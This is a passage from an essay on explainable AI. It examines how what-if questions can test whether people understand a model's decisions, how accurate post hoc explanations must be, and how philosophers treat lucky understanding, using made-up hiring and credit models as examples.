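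Kim's questions therefore mainly test predicting. An examiner can reverse them to test intervening, by asking April what she would have to change to get an interview. Rok Piltaver and colleagues set a similar task in 2014, asking people which values in a decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in a classification) had to change to alter the classification. Assessing is harder to test with what-if questions alone, because it also requires a standard for what is acceptable.

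Krishnan would rather work directly on goals such as fairness than on understanding. But a system can be fair without April being able to tell that it is, and Speith and colleagues argue that explanations are sometimes needed so that she can. They also argue that many different goals require the same few abilities, so it helps to describe those abilities separately.

### From one counterfactual to new ones

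Companies often explain a decision with a counterfactual, such as "With one year of management experience, you would have got an interview." In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) asks whether such explanations tell people what caused a model's output. He uses Woodward's definition, under which an input is a cause if some change to it would change the output while everything else stays the same. In his example, a bank's model refuses Sara a loan. She would have got it with 4,000 more in income, with 4,000 more in savings, or at a different age. Each change would be enough by itself, so income, savings and age are all causes of the refusal.

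Baron concludes that counterfactual explanations always contain some information about causes. This holds even when only a combination of changes would reverse the decision, because we can treat the combined inputs as one cause. But the explanations may leave out some causes, because the usual methods look for the smallest changes that reverse the decision. If a small rise in income would be enough, they may not report that a larger change to another input would also be enough.

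Baron imagines a dishonest bank exploiting this. Another applicant, Alex, suspects that his race counted against him, but the bank has chosen its measure of distance so that any change of race counts as larger than a change in income, savings or debt. The explanation he receives is true but never mentions race, so he can't tell whether he has grounds to contest the decision. Methods that suggest only changes an applicant could make also leave out race, even without any bad intent, because applicants can't change their race.

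Baron's remedy is to add a systematic check for other causes, but a complete list of causes could be too long. His definition counts any possible change, however extreme, so an input may qualify as a cause even if the model gives it very little weight. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the list might include most of them, and April wouldn't know where to start.

There is also a difference between having information about causes and being able to use it. Baron counts someone as having causal understanding if they have true beliefs about what caused the output, but he adds that genuine understanding also involves drawing accurate inferences about similar cases. A simple scoring system shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the company invites everyone with at least 60 points, and the system calculates the points like this:

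points = 10 × years of management experience + 2 × test marks

April has no management experience and 26 test marks, which gives her 52 points. The company tells her that one year of management experience would have got her an interview. This is true, since she would have had 62 points, and she can repeat it to others. But she can't work out from it whether six months would have been enough (no, 57 points), or four more test marks (yes, 60), or six months together with two more marks (yes, 61). If she knew the formula, she could answer these questions and many others.

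A what-if question that repeats the counterfactual in the explanation tests only April's memory, so the examiner has to ask about changes that the explanation didn't mention. April will probably answer by guessing a rule from the one case she has, and the guess may be wrong. For example, she would naturally assume that ten years of management experience are at least as good as one, but a black-box model might well rank people with long management careers lower for a junior post.

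Baron reports that another philosopher, Buijsman, would replace bare counterfactuals with explanations that include a generalisation, as the formula does. Such explanations can also be compared by depth. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock proposed that a generalisation is deeper if people can use it to answer more what-if questions correctly. Woodward's example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. "It pecked because the card was scarlet" is true but gives no reason to expect a peck at a crimson card, while "because the card was red" covers both colours. Similarly, "You have never led a software team" would be a shallower explanation for April than "You have no management experience" if the system gives credit for managing any kind of team.

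The widest generalisation isn't always the best. The pigeon might also peck when it gets food or a tickle on the chin, and "because of something stimulating" would cover all of these cases but be less informative about the actual one. The company would be giving April the same kind of explanation if it told her that she lacked something the system gives weight to. A good generalisation is broad but leaves out anything irrelevant to the case.

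Some deep explanations apply to more than one system. If a hiring model ranks women lower because its training data associated success with being a man, the same explanation may hold for other models trained on similar data. It also helps someone predict what would happen if the model were trained on different data, which is more useful to a developer than to April.

### Which what-if questions are relevant?

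Barman and colleagues propose a test of scientific understanding with three levels of questions (what, why and what-if). In April's case, the questions might be what rank she got, why she came tenth and not fifth, and how she would have ranked with more experience. A reviewer of their paper suggested that the what-if questions would be enough. Barman and colleagues reply that a person who can answer only the easier questions still has some understanding, which a test of only what-if questions would miss.

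They also think that anyone who can answer what-if questions should be able to answer why-questions, but there is reason to doubt this. Speith and colleagues note that people can learn to predict a system's outputs by observing its inputs and outputs, without knowing how it gets from one to the other. After seeing hundreds of results, the job consultant in the hiring case might correctly predict the rank of an altered CV and still give the wrong reason for it. It therefore makes sense to ask why-questions even of people who answer what-if questions well.

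Barman and colleagues distinguish what-if questions about changes to a variable within the model of a phenomenon, such as a stiffer spring, from those about outside events, such as the spring breaking. April could ask what would have happened if her test result had been better, or if five hundred more people had applied. The extra applicants might push her down the ranking without any change to her file.

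For scientific topics, Barman and colleagues want experts in each field to write a diverse and representative set of questions. Physicists can probably agree on what someone should know about a pendulum, but a company and an applicant have no such shared view of a rejection. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, extend the test to technology and choose the questions according to a person's role:

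- People who operate a device should know what happens when conditions change. A hiring manager might face the question of what the system would do with applicants from another country.
- Designers should know what happens if they build it differently, for example with another set of inputs.
- Innovators, who look for new uses, should know whether it still suits a different aim. A company might consider using its hiring system to decide on promotions.

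De Jong and De Haro developed this account for physical devices such as lasers and cranes, and say that applying it to software would need further theoretical work. A bigger difficulty is that they define technological understanding as the ability to achieve an aim by using a device. The company uses the hiring system on April, so she has none of the three roles.

The questions that test a rejected applicant's understanding have to depend on what she wants to do about the rejection. If she plans to apply again, they should cover things she can change, such as her experience and her test results. If she wants to contest the decision, they should cover things like her age and sex, which she can't change and which an explanation limited to practical advice will leave out. A test that included only one of these groups could give a good score to an explanation that was useless for her purpose.

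Some of the questions that matter most to applicants have no single right answer. If April asks what would have happened had she taken a different job five years ago, the answer depends on everything else that would have changed in her life. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests language models on 220 open questions of this kind, 113 about science and technology, 79 about the humanities and social sciences, and 28 that combine the two. Each question has its own scoring guide, and the score reflects both causal reasoning and answer quality. An examiner can avoid this complication by asking only about changes to the application itself, because running the system then shows the answer, but April would still have to work out what those changes mean for her career.

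The test should show what the explanation contributed, whichever questions the examiner chooses. Barman and colleagues suggest a way to measure how well a teacher passes on understanding. The student takes a test, talks to the teacher, and then takes a second test on the same material with different questions. Replacing the teacher with an explanation would provide the comparison that Kim's definition doesn't require. The new questions keep April from passing by remembering the old ones, but they also have to be equally hard, or her score might rise only because the second test was easier. Giving half of the applicants the tests in the opposite order would control for any difference in difficulty.

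## How accurate must an explanation be to give understanding?

Kim's accuracy condition allows an explanation to depart somewhat from the truth. Kim gives the example of showing a kindergartner a picture of humans descending from apes. The picture is strictly false, because humans and apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but it may help the child understand evolution better than the correct account would. Kim says little more about how much inaccuracy is acceptable.

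### Can people understand something through false beliefs?

Philosophers call a state factive if it requires truth. Knowledge is factive, since nobody can know that a bank is open when it is closed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that understanding-why is factive too. Hills holds that you cannot understand why something is so if it isn't so. For example, nobody can understand why a house burned down if it is still standing. Duncan Pritchard holds that you must also be right about the reason. If faulty wiring caused the fire but the owner believes that an arsonist did it, she doesn't understand why her house burned down. Likewise, if a bank blames an applicant's income for a refusal that depended on her postcode, and she believes it, she doesn't understand why she was refused.

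Lynne Rudder Baker proposed a looser view, on which understanding why something happened means knowing what it is and making reasonable sense of it. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a self-proclaimed psychic who sees someone trip and believes that he caused the fall. His friends and family humour him, so he has some reason to believe it. Baker could reply that the psychic isn't being reasonable. But an applicant can reasonably believe a plausible letter from her bank, and if the letter gives the wrong factor, she will still try to change the wrong thing.

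Philosophers tolerate more falsehood when someone understands a whole subject, such as evolution or the motion of the planets. Jonathan Kvanvig allows false beliefs about peripheral matters but not about central ones, so an expert can be wrong about a detail and still understand the field. Catherine Elgin also allows some false central beliefs. The example of the child and the apes is originally hers, and she also uses the example of Copernicus, who thought that the earth moved around the sun in a circle. That belief was false and central to his theory, but he still understood the planets better than Ptolemy had.

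Linda Zagzebski goes further and holds that understanding may not require any true beliefs about the subject. Her example is the standard figure for how fast objects fall in a vacuum, which ignores the gravity of everything except the earth. She thinks most people understand more with this figure than they would with the far more complicated truth.

The usual objection to such permissive views is that they count too many things as understanding. A coherent delusion brought on by drugs could qualify, and two people who contradicted each other on every point could understand a subject equally well. They also make it hard to explain why a student who gets a bad grade would say, "I thought I understood this, but I don't." Kvanvig avoids these problems, but he still needs to explain what makes a belief central.

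Kim uses an example about understanding a subject to relax a condition on understanding why a model made one decision. This step needs an argument because relaxing the truth requirement remains controversial for understanding-why, as Páez points out in a footnote. Kim's what-if questions suggest such an argument. A child who has seen the picture can correctly say that there would be no humans if there had never been any ape-like animals, but may also expect that the chimpanzees at the zoo could have human descendants. The falsehood causes this mistaken expectation without affecting the first answer. This also suggests a way to fill the gap in Kvanvig's view, at least for explanations of models, by treating a false belief as central if it leads people to wrong answers to the questions they need to ask.

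### Do post hoc explanations have to be wrong?

Some critics think that explanations of black-box models can't meet even a relaxed condition. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that "explanations must be wrong". She argued that an explanation that agreed perfectly with the model would equal it, so nobody would need the black box. Critics conclude that post hoc explanations only rationalise decisions by giving a plausible story, much as people do when they have to justify an impulsive choice.

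The argument is strongest against surrogate models, simple models such as small decision trees that imitate a black box as a whole. It is weaker against explanations that don't try to reproduce the model, such as "The model would have approved you with $7,000 more income." The bank can run the model to confirm that this statement is exactly true. A short explanation therefore doesn't have to contain anything false, but it does have to leave things out, and omissions can mislead people just as badly as false statements.

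A complete and true explanation is possible. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that one can explain a neural network's output by listing every weight and every route through the network, and showing that the output follows. Páez objects that nobody can verify which weights the network is using, because many different sets of weights would perform equally well. This seems mistaken for a bank that owns its model. The bank can read the weights from a file, though it may not know why training produced these and not others.

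The better objection is that no applicant could follow the list. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that an explanation must be both graspable and grounded in fact, and that these requirements are in tension. The full history of an output is too large to grasp, so anyone explaining it must leave out or average over some of the facts.

Rudin proposes replacing black boxes with models that people can read, such as short lists of rules. Räz agrees when such models predict about as well as black boxes, and cites results from 2021 suggesting that they often do for tabular data. Loan applications are tabular data, so a bank may not need a black box. If the readable model predicts worse, though, the bank gets a more accurate explanation of a model that represents the world less accurately.

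### Useful idealisations and misleading ones

Scientists often use models they know to be false to explain things. The ideal gas law, for example, treats the particles of a gas as if they never interacted. At low pressure and high temperature, these interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related, so ignoring the interactions makes it easier to see what does matter. The law fails at high pressure, where physicists have to use a different one.

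Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports that the philosopher Will Fleisher used this comparison to defend methods such as LIME. LIME fits a simple model that calculates differently from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it. But the simple model may work as an idealisation, a deliberate distortion that helps people understand. By treating unimportant features as if they had no influence, it can draw attention to those that decided the case. If this is right, imperfect agreement with the black box doesn't show that an explanation is only a rationalisation.

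The comparison with the ideal gas law shows that inaccurate explanations can give understanding, but not that any particular one does. Sullivan's counterexample is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computing power, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the simplification later had to be removed. Like the ideal gas law, the model was false, but it distorted how far nitrogen spreads, which mattered for working out who was responsible.

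Another important difference between physicists and loan applicants is that physicists know the ideal gas law is an idealisation. Pritchard relies on this in his reply to Elgin. He argues that scientists can work with the law without believing it, so they need not have any false beliefs, and that a scientist who took it literally would understand gases less well. An applicant who receives a list of weights usually cannot tell where it simplifies the model.

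Páez would drop the requirement that an explanation be true. He thinks people understand a model if they can use what they have learned, for example to answer what-if questions, fix the system or even game it. A surrogate model then only has to be "true enough", a phrase he takes from Elgin, and "causal enough" to show how the parts depend on each other. How much is enough depends on context, so a scientist may need a detailed map of causes where someone else needs only a small decision tree.

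This view fits the ability theories behind Kim's test, but it requires more truth than it seems to. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, whose account Páez builds on, keep the truth requirement because wrong what-if answers are a sign of poor understanding. Páez replies that we often can't check such answers against the world and have to rely on a theory. That is a fair point about climate or evolution, but anyone who can run a bank's model can check what it would have done with different inputs. An explanation may contain falsehoods as long as the what-if answers people draw from it are true.

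One of Páez's examples also supports Rudin's position better than his own. It is a set of short decision lists that Rudin helped design for predicting strokes, and they performed about as well as some black-box methods trained on the same data. Páez calls the lists surrogate models, but they make their own predictions instead of explaining another model's.

### Two omissions from a credit explanation

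A made-up credit model shows what "reasonably accurate" can hide. Suppose that a bank approves everyone with at least 50 points, and that its model calculates them like this:

points = income in thousands of dollars + 2 × years in job + 0.5 × years at address − 8 if the applicant is Black

Denise, who is Black, earns $44,000, has been in her job for three years and has lived at her address for two. She gets 44 + 6 + 1 − 8 = 43 points, and the bank refuses her.

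In the first case, the bank gives her the formula without the term for her address. She would calculate 42 points instead of 43, and conclude that she needed $8,000 more income when $7,000 would have been enough. She would still be right about most other changes. For example, she could tell that the bank would have approved her if she were white, since she would calculate 50 points and her actual score would be 51. Most people would call this explanation reasonably accurate. But the same omission would be serious for a neighbour who had lived at his address for twenty years, because those years are worth 10 points, more than the penalty for race.

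If the bank leaves out race instead, it can't give Denise the rest of the formula, because she would calculate 51 points and ask why it had refused her. So, like the dishonest bank in Baron's example, it tells her only that she would have got the loan with $7,000 more income. This is true, and she can correctly answer a what-if question about her income. The explanation passes Kim's accuracy condition if we apply the condition to each statement. Yet Denise doesn't know that the bank would have approved a white applicant with the same file.

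An overall accuracy score could favor an explanation that hides discrimination. If 3 in every 100 applicants are Black, a formula that leaves out race will agree with the model on at least 97 of the 100. A formula that leaves out the address could easily get more decisions wrong, because the address affects applicants of every race.

### Sullivan's framework

Sullivan proposes a way to tell acceptable idealisations from deceptive explanations. Researchers who develop or use an explanation method have to answer four questions:

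1. What is the explanation for? It might help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time.
2. What kind of idealisation does the method use, and what justifies it? Sullivan mostly considers the kind in the ideal gas law, which may distort only what makes no difference.
3. What rule would show that the method has kept to this, and does it pass?
4. Does the explanation that people receive fit its purpose, and do they know its limits?

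An idealisation fails if it goes wrong on any of these points or if the answers don't fit together.

For the third question, Sullivan suggests rules that researchers could test. The strictest, called "map", requires the explanation's model to give the same output as the black box for every possible input. Another rule, "elimination", concerns a single decision. If the explanation treats some features as irrelevant, removing any of them, alone or together, must not change the black box's decision. Researchers can relax either rule by requiring only that it hold with more than a certain probability.

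Elimination gives sensible results for Denise. Without the points for her address she has 42, and the bank still refuses her, so the explanation may leave out her address. Without the penalty for race she has 51, which changes the decision, so the explanation must include race. But another Black applicant with 30 points would have only 38 without the penalty and would still be refused, so the rule would let the bank leave race out of his explanation. He would still have good reason to want to know that the model had deducted points for his race.

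The rule is also hard to apply to large models. If an explanation treats 20 features as irrelevant, there are more than a million combinations of them to remove. Removing a feature usually means replacing it with another value, such as the average, and the result can depend on the value chosen.

Sullivan applies the framework to existing research and concludes that leading methods often fail. In one comparison of feature-weight methods, the best only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but other researchers have built models for which LIME and SHAP did not reveal the most important feature.

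These results show that a dishonest bank could fool the methods, but they don't show how often the methods mislead people about ordinary models. The map rule is also a harsh standard for LIME, which is only meant to approximate the black box for inputs close to one case. Sullivan's evidence therefore supports the paper's more cautious conclusion that the methods carry a considerable risk of failure.

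Supporters of counterfactual explanations say that these can't be false because they come from running the model itself. Sullivan replies that they still idealise, because the method has to pick a few changes from a great many. A method that leaves out race because applicants can't change it may still help them get a better result, but the bank must then present the explanation as advice and not as the reason for its decision. The bank might acceptably advise Denise that she could qualify with $7,000 more income, but not tell her that it refused her because of her income.

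The explanation may be poor even as advice. Suppose Denise finds a new employer who pays her $7,000 more. She now has no years in her job, so she loses 6 points and ends up with 44. The explanation was right about the model but didn't account for how people usually get a raise. Sullivan argues that such advice has to reflect causes in the world as well as in the model, and cites a review that found most methods don't attempt this.

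Giving several explanations with different weaknesses might help. In one set of experiments, attacks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks on SHAP did affect LIME. But nobody has a good rule for combining explanations that conflict, and Sullivan warns that several at once may confuse people. The approach is probably better for engineers who audit a model than for applicants.

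### Labels and rival explanations

Räz sees two threats to the objectivity of explanations: that idealisations compromise their truth, and that an explanation's success may depend too much on the person who receives it. In science, a whole community judges whether an explanation is graspable, but applicants have no such community. Kim's test limits the second threat because the right answers to the what-if questions stay the same even if different people need different explanations.

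To deal with the first threat, Räz wants people to at least label idealisations, and warns that the labels tend to get lost when others repeat the explanation. He also argues that a simplified explanation can mislead laypeople if experts don't say how it differs from the full one, but that saying so may cause the overload the experts wanted to avoid. Expert guidance for each person would solve this, but would take far more resources.

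A good label can be short, though. The bank could tell Denise that it has left out only factors that changed her total by less than two points. She could understand this without knowing what the factors were. The omission of race would then make the bank's statement false, which an auditor could check.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that explanations should make predictions that could turn out wrong. Otherwise they risk becoming "just so stories", a term from evolutionary biology for irrefutable tales about how a trait arose. They are mainly interested in what scientists can learn about the world from a model, but one of their examples concerns the model itself. A network had learned to recognise images of tissue with tumours, and a map showed which pixels had mattered most. The map seemed to pick out cancerous areas, but the network might have been responding to something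 else, such as bright pixels. The researchers stained the tissue to make the tumours visible, and the result was consistent with the network responding to cancerous areas.

A good test has to produce evidence that one explanation accounts for and its rivals don't. Boge and Mosig use an existing measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

explanatory power = (P(H given E) − P(H given not E)) / (P(H given E) + P(H given not E))

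The power of a hypothesis H to explain an observation E runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that H does nothing to explain E. Suppose an auditor thinks a bank's model refused someone because of either income or postcode, and considers the two equally likely. Both explanations predict the refusal equally well, so the refusal leaves each at 50%, and the power of either to explain it is 0. The auditor then raises only the income and runs the model again. If approval has a probability of 95% under the income explanation and 5% under the postcode explanation, an approval raises the probability of the income explanation to 95%, while a refusal lowers it to 5%. The income explanation's power to explain an approval is therefore (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9.

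Examiners using Kim's test should therefore choose what-if questions to which rival explanations give different answers. Denise would learn nothing about race by asking about $7,000 more income, because the model would approve her at that income whether or not it also penalised her for being Black. She would find out whether it did by asking about a change in her race alone.

### What a usable threshold would have to specify

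To set a threshold for "reasonably accurate", a regulator or researcher would first have to say what the explanation must be accurate about. In Kim's mortgage example, the model doesn't take race as an input, so an explanation that mentions only the postcode may match the model's internal workings perfectly. It would still leave out what the applicant most wanted to know, that the postcode stands in for race.

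The threshold would also need to specify the range of cases it covers. Boge and Mosig recount that the British navy gave its sailors lemons against scurvy from 1797, but that the remedy kept failing when people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. "Citrus juice cures scurvy" was accurate enough for fresh lemons but misleading in these other cases. Similarly, an explanation of a loan decision might hold for a raise of $10,000 but not for one of $100,000, and the applicant should know the range in which it holds.

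Within that range, someone has to decide how large an error is acceptable and how to count it. An error of one point is harmless to most applicants but decisive for one who has 49. It therefore makes more sense to count wrong answers about decisions than errors in the score. It also makes more sense to count them for each applicant, because an average over all applicants can hide what happens to a small group.

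Finally, the threshold would have to include a list of factors that an explanation may never omit, however little they weigh. For a loan, it might require an explanation to give the right decision for 19 out of 20 changes in income or years in the job within the stated range, and to disclose any use of race or a close substitute for it. The disclosure rule would be the hardest part to write, because many ordinary facts about an applicant are correlated with race to some degree, and the regulator would have to say how close a substitute must be to require disclosure.

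## How can a test tell understanding from lucky answers?

People can give right answers without understanding anything. To rule this out, Kim would ask variations of the same question, or several different questions, and look for answers that are both correct and consistent. Extra questions are a good remedy for guessing, but they may not catch people who reason sensibly from what they have heard and reach right answers that could easily have been wrong.

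### How many questions rule out guessing?

Someone who guesses on five questions with two options each has a 1 in 32 chance, or (1/2)^5, of getting them all right. If 100 people who understand nothing take the test by guessing, we should expect about three of them to get every answer right.

Requiring a perfect score also fails many people who do understand. Someone with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all five right only 59% of the time. Asking ten questions and accepting eight or more right answers works better. There are 1,024 equally likely ways to guess on ten two-option questions. Of these, 45 give exactly eight right answers, 10 give nine and 1 gives ten, so a guesser has a 56 in 1,024 chance of passing, or about 5.5%. The person with a 90% chance on each question now passes 93% of the time.

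Adding answer options also makes a lucky pass less likely. With the same pass mark and four options per question, a guesser passes about once in 2,400 attempts. What-if questions about a decision rarely have four sensible answers, but they can have three ("more likely", "less likely" and "no difference"), which gives a guesser a 1 in 294 chance of passing.

These figures assume that people make a new guess for each question, but they may not do so when the questions are variations of one another. Suppose an examiner asks the applicant in Kim's mortgage example about five different white-sounding names. An applicant who guesses that such a name would help, and repeats that guess each time, has an even chance of getting all five right. Different questions therefore guard against lucky guesses much better than variations do, unless some of the variations reverse the right answer.

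Examiners can also correct scores for guessing:

corrected score = right answers − wrong answers / (number of options − 1)

On ten two-option questions, a guesser gets five right and five wrong on average, for a corrected score (right minus wrong) of 0. Someone with eight right and two wrong gets 6, the expected score for a person who knew six answers and guessed the other four. The correction makes it easier to compare tests with different numbers of options, but it doesn't show who was lucky. A guesser who happens to get eight right also gets 6, and if everybody answers every question, the correction doesn't change their ranking. Negative scores are more informative. Someone with two right and eight wrong gets −6, and a group that averages well below 0 has probably been misled by the explanation.

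### When most changes make no difference

None of this helps much if the model's decision usually stays the same. Denise, the applicant in the made-up credit model, had 43 points and needed 50. Suppose an examiner asks whether the bank would still refuse her after each of these ten changes:

- a raise of $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 or $10,000
- one, two or three more years in her job
- four or eight more years at her address
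- being white instead of Black

Only two of the ten changes, the $10,000 raise and the change of race, would get her the loan, so someone who has never seen an explanation can answer "still refused" every time and get eight right. This person always passes, while someone guessing at random would pass 5.5% of the time. Asking a hundred questions with the same mix wouldn't help, because this person would get 80 right. Adding a third option wouldn't help either, because they would never choose it. The correction for guessing would treat them as knowing six of the ten answers. Observers who just repeat a model's first answer benefit in the same way.

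One solution is to measure how far people improve on this strategy:

improvement = (share right − share right for "no change") / (1 − share right for "no change")

Someone who always answers "still refused" now scores 0, someone with nine right answers scores 0.5, and someone with ten scores 1. Another solution is to choose the changes so that half of them alter the decision, and to report scores for the two halves separately. Someone who always gives the same answer then gets full marks on one half and none on the other. Experiments still need a control group that sees no explanation, because most people could work out on their own that a large raise helps.

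### Being right by accident

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* counts a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question as one form of epistemic luck. Philosophers have spent far more time on people who have good reasons for a belief but are right only by accident. Most philosophers thought knowledge was justified true belief until 1963, when Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. Philosophers now call similar stories Gettier cases.

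In the encyclopedia's version of one of them, Smith is waiting for a job interview. She sees another candidate, Nelson, count ten coins and put them back in her pocket, and she overhears the boss say that Nelson will get the job. Smith concludes that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in her pocket. But the boss misspoke. Smith will get the job, and she happens to have ten coins in her own pocket. Her belief is justified and true, but almost no philosopher would say she knows it. An examiner who asked Smith only about the coins would give her full marks, but a question about who will get the job would reveal her mistake.

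Jonathan Kvanvig used this kind of luck to argue that understanding is not a form of knowledge. In his best-known example, which *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) discusses at length, a reader picks up a book about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. Everything she learns from it is true, and she can answer any question on the subject. But most other books on the topic are full of errors, and she could just as easily have picked one of those. Kvanvig says she therefore lacks knowledge of the subject but still understands it. On his view, understanding requires true beliefs and a grasp of how they fit together, however the person came by them.

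Duncan Pritchard thinks the answer depends on the kind of luck. With intervening luck, something comes between the belief and the fact. For example, a farmer mistakes a shaggy dog for a sheep, and is right that there is a sheep in the field only because a real one is standing behind the dog. With environmental luck, the person sees the real thing, but in surroundings where a mistake would have been easy. The standard example is a driver who sees a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pritchard applies this distinction to the Comanche book. The reader doesn't understand if the book repeats rumours that happen to be true, because that luck is intervening, but she does understand if it is a reliable book on a shelf of bad ones, because that luck is only environmental.

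Pritchard makes the same point with a house fire. A man comes home to find his house in flames and asks a fire officer, who correctly tells him that a faulty breaker box caused the fire. Most of the other people in uniform are on their way to a costume party and would have given him a false answer. Pritchard thinks that the man understands why his house is burning but doesn't know why. If the man had asked a partygoer who happened to give the right answer, he would have neither knowledge nor understanding.

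### Does understanding tolerate luck?

Kevin Morris thinks that Nero could gain understanding even from the partygoer. According to Belkoniene's *Reassessing Lucky Understanding* (2022), Morris takes Pritchard to assume that nobody can gain understanding from a person who has none, and rejects this assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it reliably. Her students can plausibly come to understand it, even if she doesn't. If so, people might also gain understanding from an XAI program such as LIME, which has no understanding of its own. But the teacher's lessons are correct because she follows professional standards, while the partygoer is correct by chance, so the example supports only part of Morris's case.

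Yasha Rohwer also defends lucky understanding. In *Lucky understanding without knowledge* (2014), he objects that critics rely on cases in which all of a person's information comes from one bad source. Scientists often combine the work of many people, and a single lucky contribution might not ruin the resulting understanding.

Grimm replies to Kvanvig that luck affects knowledge and understanding alike. In one of his examples, Becky watches a blacksmith hit a chestnut, which explodes, and she concludes that the hammer made it explode. She is right this time, but the blacksmith normally heats the anvil and times his blow to the moment when the heat makes the chestnut explode. Becky would have been wrong on almost any other occasion, so Grimm thinks she doesn't understand why this chestnut exploded.

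Grimm is more lenient about accurate sources found among inaccurate ones. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne in which six children each get a book that names the capital of Austria, and only one book is right. When people are asked which child knows the capital, they tend to choose the one whose book said Vienna. So if we say that the Comanche reader understands, we should be equally willing to say that she knows, and Kvanvig's example doesn't separate understanding from knowledge.

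Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, argues that Nero was merely lucky to get good evidence, and that this kind of luck is compatible with knowledge. A bystander who sees Jesse James's face because his mask slips during a robbery is also lucky, but still knows who the robber was. A better test case is Fiona, a firefighter who examines the remains of Nero's house and correctly blames the breaker box. A grounding wire shorted at the same moment but didn't cause the fire. If it had, Fiona would have found the same evidence and still blamed the breaker box. Khalifa concludes that she doesn't reliably tell good explanations from bad ones, so her understanding is at best second-rate. A colleague who recognised both possibilities and left the question open would be a more reliable judge.

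Belkoniene objects that the example confuses luck with carelessness. As an experienced firefighter, Fiona had reason to suspect the wire and should have checked it. In Belkoniene's revised story, the city has decided to fit every house with wires that can't short, and Fiona helped install some of them. Unknown to her, Nero's house is the only one that still has the old kind. She is now justified in blaming the breaker box, though still lucky to be right. She can also say what would have happened with an old wire and what a voltmeter would have shown. Belkoniene sees no reason to think that a colleague who took the voltmeter readings understands the fire any better.

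Belkoniene also distinguishes understanding a case from recognising which other cases are like it. Becky understands why this chestnut exploded, but she would wrongly give the same explanation for the others. A rejected applicant might understand her own refusal and still be wrong about her neighbour's, if the bank uses a different model for the neighbour's branch. An examiner testing whether she understands her own refusal should therefore not penalise mistakes about her neighbour's.

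This dispute affects how we should read Kim's no-luck condition. Kim builds on Alison Hills's ability theory, and Belkoniene notes that on this theory people can understand something even if their beliefs about it are true by luck. The condition fits the theory well if it excludes only lucky answers to the examiner's questions. If it excludes every kind of epistemic luck, it is stricter than the theory, and Kim doesn't argue for the stricter requirement.

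### What people say about lucky understanding

Both sides rely on their intuitions about these stories. In *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019) surveyed philosophers recruited through blogs and other participants recruited through an online marketplace. After excluding people who failed comprehension questions or didn't finish, they had 448 participants. Each person read one of four stories, two of which were about understanding why, in a version with or without luck.

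In one of these, a scientist called Kate wants to know what caused a chemical reaction. She picks one of several instruments, and it correctly indicates oxygen. In the lucky version, someone has tampered with all the other instruments, which would have indicated hydrogen. Participants rated whether Kate understood, and whether she knew, from 1 (strongest disagreement) to 7 (strongest agreement). The average rating for understanding was 5.66 with luck and 5.57 without it. For knowledge, it was 5.28 with luck and 5.68 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

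Philosophical training made some difference. These are the averages for the two stories about understanding why:

| Rating and participants | With luck | Without luck |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, less training | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| Understanding, master's or PhD in philosophy | 5.35 | 5.24 |
| Knowledge, less training | 5.67 | 5.88 |
| Knowledge, master's or PhD in philosophy | 4.73 | 5.49 |

The trained philosophers' averages seem to fit Pritchard's view, since luck lowered their ratings of knowledge but not of understanding. But luck's effect on knowledge ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Among the 24 people who rated themselves highly expert in epistemology (the theory of knowledge), luck lowered ratings of both understanding (from 5.85 to 4.64) and knowledge (from 5.38 to 3.55). These results seem closer to Grimm's view, though 24 people are too few to settle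 much. All the lucky stories involved environmental luck, so the experiment didn't test how people judge intervening luck.

Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo tested both kinds of luck in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*. In one version of the chestnut story, Becky really saw the hammer break the chestnut on the one occasion when it did (environmental luck). In another, she had accidentally eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucination happened to match what was in front of her (intervening luck). Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether she understood, or knew, why the chestnut exploded. Their ratings for the first version were not significantly different from those for a story without luck, but ratings for the hallucination version dropped to around the middle of the scale. So people without special training seem to care about intervening luck and largely ignore environmental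 luck. They also seem to treat understanding and knowledge alike, since the ratings for the two were about the same in both versions.

These ratings show how people use the word "understand", but they can't show whether someone who got the right answers by luck will keep getting them, which matters more to an applicant deciding what to do next.

### Right answers from the wrong feature

An explanation of a model can produce lucky answers by naming a feature that merely goes along with the one the model uses. Suppose that a bank refuses a car loan to anyone who has lived at their address for less than three years. Rosa rents her flat and moved in two years ago. The bank's explanation method tells her that the model refused her because she rents. This is false, but tenants move more often than owners, so her predictions will usually be right:

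| Applicant | Rosa's prediction | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rents, two years at address | Refusal | Refusal |
| Owns, ten years at address | Approval | Approval |
| Rents, ten years at address | Refusal | Approval |
| Owns, two years at address | Approval | Refusal |

Suppose 95% of the bank's applicants are like those in the top two rows. An examiner picks ten past applications at random and asks Rosa what the model would have decided if her application had looked like each one. She has a 60% chance of getting all ten right and a 99% chance of getting at least eight. A longer test makes the problem worse. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 80, Rosa would almost always pass, although a guesser almost never would.

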